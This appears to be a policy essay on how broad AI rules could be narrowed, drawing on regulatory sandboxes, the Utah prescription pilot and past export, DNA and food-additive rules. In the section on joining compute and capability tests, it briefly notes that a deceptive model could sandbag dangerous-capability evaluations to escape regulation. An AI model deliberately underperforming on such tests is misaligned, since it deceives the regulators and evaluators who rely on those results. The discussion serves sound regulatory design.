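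Suppose a high-risk category covers software that schedules job interviews, and one maker tests its product on 5,000 applicants and finds that it has no effect on who gets hired. The maker can use this result to get its own product approved. But before officials can exempt all such software, they have to find out whether other makers' products behave the same way, define the exemption so that it doesn't cover anything more dangerous, and persuade whoever has the power to change the rule.

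Progress from sandbox evidence to a narrower definition tends to stop after the firm's final report, because a sandbox gives relief to one company while a definition applies to everybody. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the office can adjust how a rule applies to one participant for a set period, but only the legislature or the responsible agency can change the rule itself.

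### What the British studies measured

Cornelli and colleagues studied whether entering the FCA's sandbox helped firms raise money. The FCA had accepted 118 firms in five groups, starting in November 2016. Since the groups entered at different times, the researchers could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later. They also compared participants with firms that never entered, matching them by age, industry, location and the chief executive's gender.

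Both comparisons produced almost the same result. Firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000, over the following two years, and were 50% more likely to raise any. The effect was larger for small and young firms, which investors know least about, and smaller for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law and presumably needed less help from a case officer. The published version, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues' *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also reports that participants were more likely to survive and filed more patents.

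This is good evidence that sandboxes help start-ups, but funding is a poor measure of what the regulator learned. A trial that exposed a dangerous product would teach a regulator a lot and probably reduce the firm's funding. The effect on funding was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, and a test lasted six months, so investors put in much of the extra money before the FCA had a final report. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that acceptance into the sandbox acted as a certificate of quality.

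Cornelli and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that it was too early to assess sandboxes' effects on consumers or financial stability, which a lawmaker would need to know before narrowing a rule. They expected regulators to use what they learned to adapt rules quickly, but they didn't count the rules that changed. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found positive externalities, meaning benefits beyond the participants, but this finding concerns the industry rather than the law.

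Some sandboxes have led to general rules. Malaysia's central bank let firms that send money abroad check customers' identities remotely, and later issued rules that allowed the practice more widely. Identity checks are well suited to sandbox testing because a firm does thousands of them and can soon find out how many went wrong.

### The EU's sandboxes will report late

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries. The Omnibus moved the deadline from August 2, 2026 to August 2, 2027. A participating company and the national authority agree on a written plan, which can include supervised testing in real conditions. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaking the Act, although it remains liable for any damage it causes. Article 59 also lets some participants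 reuse personal data collected for other purposes, if strict safeguards apply and the system serves a public interest such as health.

When a company leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, what happened and what both sides learned. The company can use it to help show that its product complies. The authority must also send yearly reports to the Commission's AI Office and to a board of national representatives. These reports can recommend changes to the Act, and the Commission has to take them into account.

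The Act therefore allows one sandbox trial to lead to a general rule, since the Commission could use exit reports as the evidence it needs to add a new exemption from the high-risk category. But an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, so an outsider who doubted the exemption might have to rely on a summary.

The timing is also poor. A sandbox's first yearly report is due a year after it opens, so a country that opens its sandbox on the new deadline will report in August 2028. By then the duties for Annex III systems will already apply. The Commission must report on whether to extend Annex III by August 2, 2028, too early to make much use of those sandboxes' findings. It may not be able to use them fully until its general review of the Act, due a year later.

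The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to open an EU-wide sandbox. It would accept AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Like the national sandboxes, it would test systems in use rather than the underlying models, so it is unlikely to help the Commission decide whether 10^25 FLOP is the right threshold.

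Spain started early, setting up a pilot by royal decree in November 2023. In April 2025 the government chose 12 high-risk systems to take part. There were no high-risk duties in force to relax, so participants instead practised meeting the future requirements with help from officials and advisers. In December 2025 the Spanish AI agency published 16 guides that drew on the pilot and covered subjects such as risk management and human oversight.

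Those guides should make compliance cheaper, but they explain how to meet the duties and don't address which systems should be exempt. The pilot was also too small to show which systems the law should cover. Annex III has eight areas, so 12 systems average one or two per area at most. If all 27 EU countries ran a sandbox of that size, they would test 324 systems, or about 40 per area if the systems were spread evenly. That would be enough to compare different makers' products if the authorities all recorded the same things.

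### Utah's agreements and its chatbot law

Utah's Office of AI Policy can grant companies relief from regulations. Under its *Regulatory Relief Process*, an applicant for a health pilot submits a proposal of 2 to 10 pages, then one of 20 to 50 pages or more, which outside experts review. The office tries out the product and looks for ways to make it fail. The company then signs a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with the office and the head of the agency that regulates the field. The agreement can waive a rule, cap penalties or give the company time to correct violations. It lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice.

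Participants file data every month. By the end of the eleventh month they also submit an annual report, in which they can ask for an extension, a change in the law or both. A company may well prefer the extension, because a change in the law would give its rivals the same permission, which most of them now lack.

The state's first agreement, announced in TechBuzz News (2024) on December 2, 2024, was with ElizaChat, whose app helps teenagers talk about their mental health. Utah passed H.B. 452, a law on mental-health chatbots, the following spring, so it looks as if the trial led to the law.

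Utah had proposals for legislation on mental-health AI before its agreement with ElizaChat had produced any results. Utah Office of AI Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) contained both the proposals and news of the agreement, which had barely begun. The supporting evidence came from a survey of licensed professionals, a listening tour and focus groups. About 5% of Utah's therapists had reported that AI had harmed a client. The office's *ElizaChat* page still gives no results.

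The law is nevertheless a good example of a narrow definition. It covers chatbots that hold conversations like a patient's with a therapist, if people would reasonably believe the chatbot can provide therapy. It leaves out software that only plays a scripted meditation exercise. It limits what companies may do with users' personal information and requires the chatbot to disclose that it is AI. Utah's legislature could draw these lines by asking people who knew the field, which is much quicker than running a trial.

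### Results from the prescription pilot

Doctronic runs the Utah pilot with the most published data. The company's AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs but can't issue new prescriptions or change doses. The first agreement ran from October 2025 to October 2026. In the first phase, a physician has to approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacist.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Either the first or a second physician agreed with 97%. The AI referred the other 28% to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

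For every 1,000 requests, that works out to 720 recommended renewals, about 22 of which neither physician supported. The AI also referred 280 requests, about 87 of them unnecessarily. Not all of the 22 are mistakes, since physicians often disagree with each other. According to State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical licensing board, the physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review.

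After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. It also did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it went live, called for its immediate suspension in April 2026. The office responded by setting up a joint working group with the board.

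The office has also tightened the agreement by removing two drugs, butalbital and flecainide. Doctronic must now fill 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, rather than 250 in total, before the company can ask to move to the second phase, in which the AI can send renewals straight to the pharmacist. These sensible changes show that a regulator can learn from a trial while it is running, but they apply only to Doctronic and don't change the general rules on who may renew a prescription.

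More evidence should come from Utah. State documents name at least seven participating companies, including one that treats mild acne and one that provides physical therapy exercises. The presentation to the licensing board mentioned about 40 new proposals. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that the state had approved three more health pilots. But unless the legislature renews the office beyond July 2027, the office that should learn from these pilots could close before a one-year pilot that began in October 2026 ends.

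### The proposed federal sandbox

In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, a bill for a national scheme. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it would let AI developers obtain two-year waivers from federal regulations, renewable up to four times for a total of ten years. Congress would receive regular reports on how often agencies had waived or modified their rules.

Those counts would be a weak basis for narrowing a law. If 50 companies ask to escape the same rule, the rule may be pointless, or it may be expensive to follow because it prevents harm. Congress would need to know what happened to the companies' customers while the rule was off. The length of the waivers is another concern. Utah's agreements can last three years at most, but if federal agencies routinely renewed waivers, a company could escape a rule for a decade without anyone deciding that the rule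 was too broad.

### How much a trial can prove

Firms that volunteer for a sandbox are likely to be more careful than the average firm, partly because the rules select for care. Utah Code requires participants to show that they have technical expertise, enough money and an effective plan to control the risks. These conditions are sensible, but they exclude the firms that most need oversight.

Suppose careful firms' products harm one customer in 10,000 and careless firms' products harm one in 500. If only careful firms enter the sandbox, the trial's estimate will be one in 10,000. If careless firms have 40% of the market, the true rate is about 8.6 in 10,000. An official who exempted the whole class would be relying on an estimate less than one-eighth of the true rate.

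Participants also behave differently under supervision. When a physician approves every renewal, a lack of injuries is weak evidence of what the AI would do alone. How often physicians overrule it is better evidence, and Utah asks for that figure. A good result therefore supports an exemption only for products that do the same job with the same safeguards.

Small samples make it especially hard to rule out rare harms. Let p be the chance that one use causes serious harm, and n the number of uses in the trial. The chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the trial leaves plausible:

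p ≈ 3/n

After 250 prescriptions without a serious injury, the regulator can be 95% confident only that the serious injury rate is below 3/250, or 1.2%, which would be far too high for routine renewals. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 prescriptions without a serious injury.

### Where sandboxes could help

These limits matter less when a harm is common and officials can see it. A trial with 300 uses and no harm is enough to rule out a harm rate above 1%. Hiring discrimination is harder to spot in a single case but shows up in the totals. Suppose a tool shortlists 20% of men and 16% of women with similar qualifications. A trial with about 1,450 applicants of each sex would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a large employer can receive that many applications in a few weeks.

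Sandboxes are therefore best suited to definitions based on how people use AI. They could help the Commission decide which recruitment or exam-scoring tools belong in the high-risk category, or help a state decide which medical tasks require a licensed professional. Officials can also use them to measure how much time and money compliance takes. Spain's participants worked through the high-risk requirements before these became mandatory, so officials could have recorded their hours and spending.

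A sandbox can do much less to narrow the definition of a frontier model. Utah's office is rightly less willing to test a product when the possible harm is greater or harder to undo, but this rules out the cases that frontier laws are about. Even a large trial would miss the main risk of misuse, because somebody planning a biological attack wouldn't sign up to be a supervised test user.

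## What happened when earlier technology rules were narrowed?

AI laws are too new to show what happens to a broad definition over ten or twenty years, but older rules on exported computers, genetic engineering, cancer-causing food additives and hacking tools are not. In all four cases, governments wrote a broad definition to cover a danger they understood poorly, and later learned that the definition also covered many harmless things.

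### The speed limit on exported computers

The US government requires a licence to export the most powerful computers to certain countries, because a machine that forecasts the weather can also help design a nuclear weapon. In the 1990s officials decided which computers needed a licence by estimating how many millions of operations each could theoretically perform per second (MTOPS). The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explained in its 1998 report *Export Controls* that a higher figure meant greater raw speed but didn't show how well a machine would do a given job. MTOPS was therefore a proxy, much as training compute is, although MTOPS measured operations per second and training compute is a total number of operations.

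The Commerce Department set the limit at 195 MTOPS in 1992, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers, and the third included China, Russia, India and Israel. The table shows the general limit until 1994 and, after that, the limit for civilian buyers in the third tier.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
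|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year on average, but the increases were very uneven. It stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years and then rose 27-fold in 30 months. Some increase was clearly necessary, because by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many ordinary office machines would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit.

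The limit could rise this often because the President could change it without new legislation. Congress slowed the process in November 1997, after reports that American computers had reached weapons laboratories in Russia and China. Under the new law, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and the sale needed a licence if any of four departments objected within ten days. The President could raise that level only by sending Congress a report and then waiting six months. The report had to cover whether other countries sold similar machines, every military use for them, and the effect on national security.

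The waiting period sometimes left two limits in force at once. In August 2000 President Clinton raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) added the new figure to the regulations that October. The notification limit stayed at 12,500 MTOPS until February 2001. For six months, a company selling a 20,000 MTOPS machine to a Chinese university needed no licence but still had to notify the government. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days.

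### Ordinary machines linked together

The bigger problem was that buyers could legally get around the limit by linking ordinary computers into clusters, since none of the parts needed a licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that such clusters reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President had just set. The fastest mass-market chips then ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so about twenty would reach that total if their speeds were simply added together, though this overstates a cluster's performance. A research centre in India had already built a cluster, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

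California's frontier law has a similar gap when two companies share the training of one model.

Experts disagreed about how much the clusters mattered. Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build because, without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. A Defense Department analysis in 2001 found that clusters did not match single machines of the same nominal speed, but the State Department concluded that clusters had made effective control impossible. If the State Department was right, the government should have raised the limit, because it cost American companies sales without denying anyone a capability. The Defense Department's finding, if correct, meant the government still had good reason to withhold the large single machines.

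### Raising the limit on the industry's forecast

The government raised the limit again without settling that question. In January 2002 President Bush more than doubled it, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The administration justified the change by saying that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would be widely available early that year, and it named ten companies as suppliers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that when auditors contacted the ten companies that spring, only one, Unisys, was making such a server, and some of the others had no plans to.

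The forecast had come from the computer industry, and the review had begun with a letter from an industry coalition. The Commerce Department could have studied foreign supply itself, but officials told GAO they lacked the resources. The required analysis of military uses was equally inadequate. In August 2000 the President's report had covered only 22 of 172 known military uses below the new limit. In 2002 Defense Department officials admitted that the limit had been based on the market and the government's ability to control sales. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the department's own military computing needs.

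The law was meant to keep certain military abilities from certain countries regardless of the market, but officials set the limit relative to what the market offered. They reasoned that an American licence requirement protects nobody if China can buy an equivalent machine from Japan or build one from parts. That is reasonable when such machines are available, but in early 2002 they mostly weren't.

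Keeping the old limit for another year would also have imposed little burden. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and it approved 15. GAO did not show that the higher limit helped any weapons programme, but the government had no good way of finding out. It had more than 700 outstanding checks on how Chinese buyers were using the computers they already had, and it had been unable to complete them.

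Those missing checks also undermined an earlier attempt to narrow the rule by type of buyer. From 1996 to 2000 the government set a higher limit for civilian buyers than for military ones. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence. Sun got the machine back, but the case showed that a promise of civilian use is unreliable if nobody can visit the buyer.

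### A better measure after ten years

Experts had told the government that MTOPS was a poor measure long before it changed the metric. A study for the Commerce and Defense Departments reached that conclusion in November 1995. At a December 1997 meeting, officials, companies and academics found that computers' real performance could differ from their MTOPS rating by a factor of two.

McLoughlin and Fergusson report that President Clinton said in January 2001 that he wanted to end the controls because no meaningful measure existed, but kept them because the 1997 law required him to. The Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that replacing MTOPS would require a new statute. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant provisions.

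In 2004 the Defense and Energy Departments reviewed the government's computing needs and benchmark tests, and proposed a new measure of computer performance. The United States took the proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls, and members agreed to it in December 2005. The President reported to Congress in February 2006, and the rule took effect on April 24. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) mentions no new statute. The government used the existing reporting procedure, so it could perhaps have replaced the old measure, MTOPS, years earlier.

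The new measure is called adjusted peak performance (APP):

APP = w1 × R1 + w2 × R2 + ...

Each R is the top speed of one processor on high-precision calculations, in trillions of operations per second. Each w is a weight, set at 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Vector processors apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were especially useful for military research. The new limit was 0.75, so a computer built from non-vector processors could reach 2.5 trillion operations per second (0.75 / 0.3) before its seller needed a licence, while one built from vector processors could reach only about 0.83 trillion (0.75 / 0.9).

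MTOPS had also counted the low-precision operations that ordinary computers' chips use for sound and video, which overstated those computers' scientific performance by up to a factor of two. Under the new formula, the government could exempt common machines and still control the specialised ones that worried it, which no single MTOPS threshold could do. The weights were crude (the Bureau of Industry and Security called the 0.3 weight "a rough approximation"), but they were based on tests of how the two kinds of computer performed on real work.

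The officials who kept raising the main limit also forgot some of the others. A provision on licence processing still used a threshold of 500 MTOPS because, the bureau admitted, people had "repeatedly overlooked" it. An anti-terrorism control still applied above 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of Intel's 386 chip from 1985. The bureau converted that number to the new measure without asking whether it still made sense.

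The new limit later went out of date too. Wassenaar members agreed to raise it in December 2009, but the President's report did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to the official summary reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The 60-day wait therefore began fourteen months after the agreement.

### Genetic engineering after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from one species to the DNA of another, usually inside a bacterium that then copied them. The result is called recombinant DNA. Some of these biologists feared they might accidentally turn a harmless bacterium into an infectious one. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to agree on precautions.

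The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They banned some experiments and set safety requirements for the rest. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists work through gloves fixed into air-tight cabinets. Many experiments also had to use bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory.

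These measures were precautionary. In *Testimony/California State Legislature*, Singer (1977) told lawmakers that nobody had yet shown that the experiments could produce a dangerous organism.

Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, later wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew that E. coli K-12, the standard laboratory strain, was unlikely to start an epidemic. But the NIH had included no procedure for changing the guidelines, so they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science advanced.

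The evidence on K-12 came from an expert review and an experiment. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the strain was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. The NIH planned the experiment, in which researchers would put the genes of a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and expose mice to the bacteria. Opponents sued in May 1977 to stop it, but in March 1978 a court declined to block it. The researchers reported in 1979 that the living bacteria had not infected the mice. By then the NIH had relaxed the guidelines once, based mainly on expert judgment.

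That first revision took two years. The NIH's advisory committee started work in January 1977, and the new guidelines took effect in January 1979 after several hearings and a 136-page proposal that the NIH mailed to more than 2,500 people. The revised guidelines lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous.

They also set out how to make further changes. Anyone could propose a change, and the NIH would publish it at least 30 days before a committee meeting. The committee would debate it in public and vote, and the director would decide. The NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months, according to Talbot.

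*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the main steps by which the NIH relaxed its rules. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with E. coli K-12, which about 80% of all studies used. In November it did the same for other experiments and cut the paperwork again. In July 1981, about five years after the first guidelines, it exempted research with K-12 and a few similar organisms altogether, which freed most of the field from the rules.

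Just before that exemption, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Regulation of Genetic Engineering* estimated that scientists could do about 85% of permitted experiments at the lowest level of containment, and that about 97% no longer needed federal registration or review. The guidelines still applied to those experiments, so the figures reflect lighter duties rather than exemptions. The NIH reduced the duties first and exempted experiments later, when it had more experience.

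In 1981, two prominent biologists proposed turning the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research into a voluntary code. The NIH advisory committee voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

The NIH could change the rules in small steps because it had issued them itself. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, but none became law. If Congress had copied the 1976 guidelines into a statute, as California did with the 10^26 threshold from a federal order, each change might have needed a new act.

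### What the DNA guidelines cost and missed

The early rules did some damage, but not much for a precaution against an epidemic. While the NIH banned the cloning of the hepatitis B virus, two European groups gained about a year's lead on American researchers. Some drug companies also had to build more secure laboratories before they could start work.

The guidelines also missed cell fusion, because they defined the danger by technique. Fusing whole cells from different microbes mixes more genetic material than recombinant DNA does, though less efficiently. The Office of Technology Assessment found that nobody had assessed its risks and that no federal body oversaw it. Private companies could also ignore the guidelines, although most chose to follow them.

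Removing federal review also had a drawback. One scientist applied to work with DNA from a species that can make a powerful nerve poison, and didn't mention the poison. A committee member happened to know the species, and the committee turned the application down. Once most experiments no longer went to the NIH, catching an omission like this depended on the scientists and their own institutions.

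Relaxing the recombinant DNA rules looks right in hindsight. Talbot wrote in 1983 that researchers had made millions of recombinant DNA clones in thousands of laboratories without anyone demonstrating an actual hazard.

### The Delaney Clause and the one-in-19-billion risk

Better measurement can also make a rule broader. In 1958 Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. This provision, known as the Delaney Clause, applied at any dose. That was defensible at the time because scientists could not say what dose of a carcinogen was safe, and the clause affected few substances.

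The Delaney Clause applied to more substances as science improved, although Congress had not changed its wording. Laboratories tested more chemicals on animals, often at very high doses, and found more carcinogens. Chemists went from measuring residues in parts per million to detecting parts per billion, and then even less, so traces that nobody could have detected in 1958 became grounds for a ban.

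The FDA could not set the clause aside even when a ban was very unpopular. In 1977 it proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because rats that ate large amounts had developed bladder tumours. Congress suspended the ban that November and kept renewing the suspension for more than twenty years, but it left the rule unchanged for everything else. Scientists eventually concluded that the tumours came from a process specific to rats.

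The FDA then tried to narrow the clause itself. In 1986 it approved two dyes for cosmetics under a similar clause for colour additives, although both had caused cancer in animals. It estimated the lifetime risk of cancer at one in 9 million for Red No. 19 and one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had used both dyes, Red No. 19 would have caused about 27 cancers over their lifetimes, and Orange No. 17 most likely none.

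In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that the risks were trivial but still ruled against the FDA. Courts often let agencies ignore trivial cases, but the judges concluded that Congress had deliberately ruled that out here. The FDA therefore could not exempt trivial risks, even though it could measure them far better than anyone could in 1958.

The FDA had more success on what counts as an additive. In *Scott v. FDA* (1984), another appeals court let it approve a dye that contained traces of a carcinogen, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. So the agency could narrow the clause slightly, but only where the wording allowed it.

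The Delaney clause caused the most trouble with pesticides. It applied when processing concentrated a residue above the legal limit for the raw crop, as can happen when a factory boils tomatoes down to paste. It could keep a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk off the market while older, more dangerous ones, approved before modern testing, stayed in use. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences called this the "Delaney paradox" in 1987 and recommended a single standard of negligible risk for all pesticides in food. The Environmental Protection Agency adopted a similar policy in 1988, but a court struck it down in *Les v. Reilly* (1992).

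Congress took pesticides out of the clause in August 1996, 38 years after passing it and nine years after the Academy's report. The Food Quality Protection Act instead requires a "reasonable certainty" that a residue will do no harm, so a trivial cancer risk no longer triggers a ban. The new standard also covers risks that the clause ignored. It is stricter in some ways, because regulators have to add up a person's exposure from food, water and household use and normally allow an extra margin of safety for children.

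The clause still covers ordinary additives. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food, while explaining that the dye causes cancer in male rats in a way that does not occur in humans.

### Hacking tools and the people who fix software

The Wassenaar countries made a different kind of mistake in December 2013, when they added tools for "intrusion software" to their control list. They wanted to stop European companies from selling spyware to repressive governments, after journalists and activists had revealed such sales. They defined intrusion software as software designed both to evade security tools or defeat a device's protections and to take data, change data, or make a program carry out outside instructions.

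The drafters left the intrusion software itself uncontrolled and covered only the systems for creating, operating or delivering it, along with the technical knowledge needed to develop it. But security researchers create and share the same knowledge. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser often writes a short program that exploits it to prove the flaw is real, then sends the program and an explanation to the browser's maker. If the maker is abroad, the researcher could be exporting controlled technology.

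Most people in the field noticed the controls only when the US Bureau of Industry and Security published its draft version in May 2015. The draft required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Google warned that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences, partly because its engineers discuss security flaws across borders. That autumn HP pulled out of a Tokyo hacking contest, where researchers win prizes for showing how to break into phones, because of legal complications under Japan's version of the controls. The bureau received more than 250 comments on its draft, most of them critical.

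The bureau never adopted the draft. In March 2016 the US government agreed to seek a change to the international text, and any change required the consent of all 41 members. It mostly failed that December and succeeded a year later. The 2017 text exempts technology exchanged to report and fix a flaw or to respond to an attack, as well as software that only installs authorised updates. The United States did not bring its own version of the controls into force until March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

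In those years the governments learned how security researchers work, which they could have found out in 2013 by asking them. Nobody had measured anything new. European governments had applied the original text since the end of 2014 and seem to have interpreted it more narrowly than the Americans did in their draft, so part of the problem was the draft itself.

The exemptions depend on purpose. A program is exempt when a researcher sends it to a company that will fix the flaw, but the same program may need a licence when a dealer sells it to somebody who will use it to break in. This distinction is sensible but hard to enforce, because a spyware company can call its work research. In November 2021 the US government acted more directly by adding the Israeli company NSO Group, one of the best-known spyware sellers, to a list of businesses that Americans may not supply without a licence.

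### Evidence and the power to use it

In these cases, better evidence narrowed a rule only when someone had the power to act on it. The NIH took two years to make its first revision and about three months for each later one. The main difference was that it had by then written a procedure for making revisions. The FDA had precise risk estimates but almost no power to act on them. The President could raise the computer limit within weeks, but a flawed measure remained in place for a decade because officials believed only Congress could replace it.

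Narrowing also went badly when officials had the power to change a rule but lacked good evidence. The 2002 increase in the computer limit was quick and legal, but it relied on a sales forecast that proved wrong. The DNA guidelines are the best model of the four cases because the NIH had both the authority to change them and a public procedure in which others could challenge its evidence.

Narrowing the rules is less likely to work as well for AI as it did for recombinant DNA. K-12 was much the same organism in every laboratory, so biologists could study it once and rely on the result for years. AI companies release new models every few months, and regulators can infer much less about the next model from tests of the last. The feared harms from recombinant DNA also never occurred, whereas AI agents have already broken into real companies' systems. Regulators therefore can't assume that the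 evidence on AI will be as reassuring.

The comparison with exported computers also has limits. When the government raised the MTOPS limit, it exempted machines of a known speed that were becoming common. A government that raises a compute threshold may exempt models more capable than those it first meant to cover, because algorithms keep getting more efficient. A mistake would also be harder to contain, because anyone can copy an openly released model in minutes, while a buyer has to ship, house and maintain a supercomputer.

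The FDA could estimate how small a risk was. Toxicologists fed a dye to rats at several doses and used the results to estimate the danger to people at much lower ones. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate of the risk that an AI model will help someone carry out a biological attack, so an AI regulator with full power to exempt trivial risks would still struggle to identify them. The hacking-tool controls are a closer match, since the same AI model can find a flaw for someone who will fix it or someone who will exploit it. An exemption for defensive work can cover a particular use of the model, but it doesn't establish whether the model itself is safe to leave outside the law.

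## How can a definition be narrowed without leaving a way round it?

When officials narrow a definition, companies can build just outside it. In the 1990s, buyers got round the limit on exported computers by linking ordinary machines. An AI developer can end up below a compute threshold by becoming more efficient, even without trying to avoid the law. The policy analyst Dean Ball pointed out in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that companies generally want to grow, so few will shrink to escape a rule for large firms. But companies also like to cut costs, and compute is one of them. A narrower definition therefore has to exclude harmless models and still cover a dangerous one built with little compute.

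### Keep the reports, drop the heavy duties

A legislature can split a law's duties into layers, each with its own definition. Developers of a broad class of models would have to register them, state their training compute and test results, and report serious incidents. Developers of a much smaller class would also have to pay for outside testing and protect their models against theft. As evidence comes in, officials would narrow only the smaller class. If they exempted a dangerous model from the stricter duties by mistake, they would still know that it exists, who made it and how it scored on tests.

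The reporting layer can be cheap. Kumar and Manning expect 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If reporting costs $50,000 per model, the developers of these models would pay about $8 million a year in total. Heavy duties at $2 million per model would cost them $330 million.

Heim and Koessler, who recommend compute as an initial filter, support this design. They would also let a few precautions, such as guarding a model against theft, apply from the compute threshold, as long as the developer could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary. They think the EU's AI Act could work this way if its code of practice set stricter requirements for the systemic-risk models that did worst in safety tests. The EU already has a similar filter for online platforms. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it poses to society, and what it must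 do next depends on what it finds.

Light duties may grow heavier, because once a register exists, a legislature can easily add requirements after every scandal, until the $50,000 report costs $500,000. The reporting layer also has its own threshold. If reporting starts at 10^25 FLOP, an efficient model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP is in neither layer, and officials may never hear of it.

### "And" and "or"

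A law can cover that model by adding a capability test to the compute threshold, but the result depends on whether the law joins the two with "and" or "or". The table shows four invented models under three rules.

| Model | Compute | Score for dangerous ability | Compute alone | Compute *or* score | Compute *and* score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | High | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B | High | Low | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
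| C | Low | High | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| D | Low | Low | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Joining the two conditions with "or" widens the definition to cover the efficient model C, because a model has to meet only one of them. Joining them with "and" narrows the definition enough to exclude the large, harmless model B, but it still misses C. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* uses this difference to explain why one version of California's SB 1047 guarded against missing models like C and the other against covering models like B.

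Joining the conditions with "and" also makes the definition easier to avoid, because a developer only has to fail one condition and can choose whichever is easier. Heim and Koessler warn that a company or a deceptive model could deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. With "or", a developer would have to keep both the compute and the score low.

Brundage and colleagues suggest using several tests, with the definition covering any model that meets at least one. One test would measure general ability and others particular dangers, since a model trained on certain kinds of data could be dangerous in one field and mediocre at everything else. Using more tests also produces more false alarms. If three tests each wrongly flag 5% of harmless models, and their errors are independent, together they flag about 14%.

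Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise the more serious problem that a law applying only to models with dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for those abilities. The public currently depends on developers for much of what it knows about the risks, so a badly designed legal test could leave everyone knowing less.

Lawmakers can deal with this by joining the criteria with "or" for reporting and "and" for the heavy duties. A developer would have to report a model and properly test it for dangerous abilities if it had used a lot of compute *or* scored highly on a cheap public benchmark. The heavy duties would apply only if the model met at least one of those conditions *and* did well on the dangerous-ability test. In the table, A, B and C would be reported, and only A and C would carry heavy duties. A developer could not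 escape these duties by declining to test, because the obligation to test would not depend on the result. Using the dangerous-ability test alone would also pick out A and C, but every developer would have to run it, including the maker of D.

### Thresholds that follow the leading models

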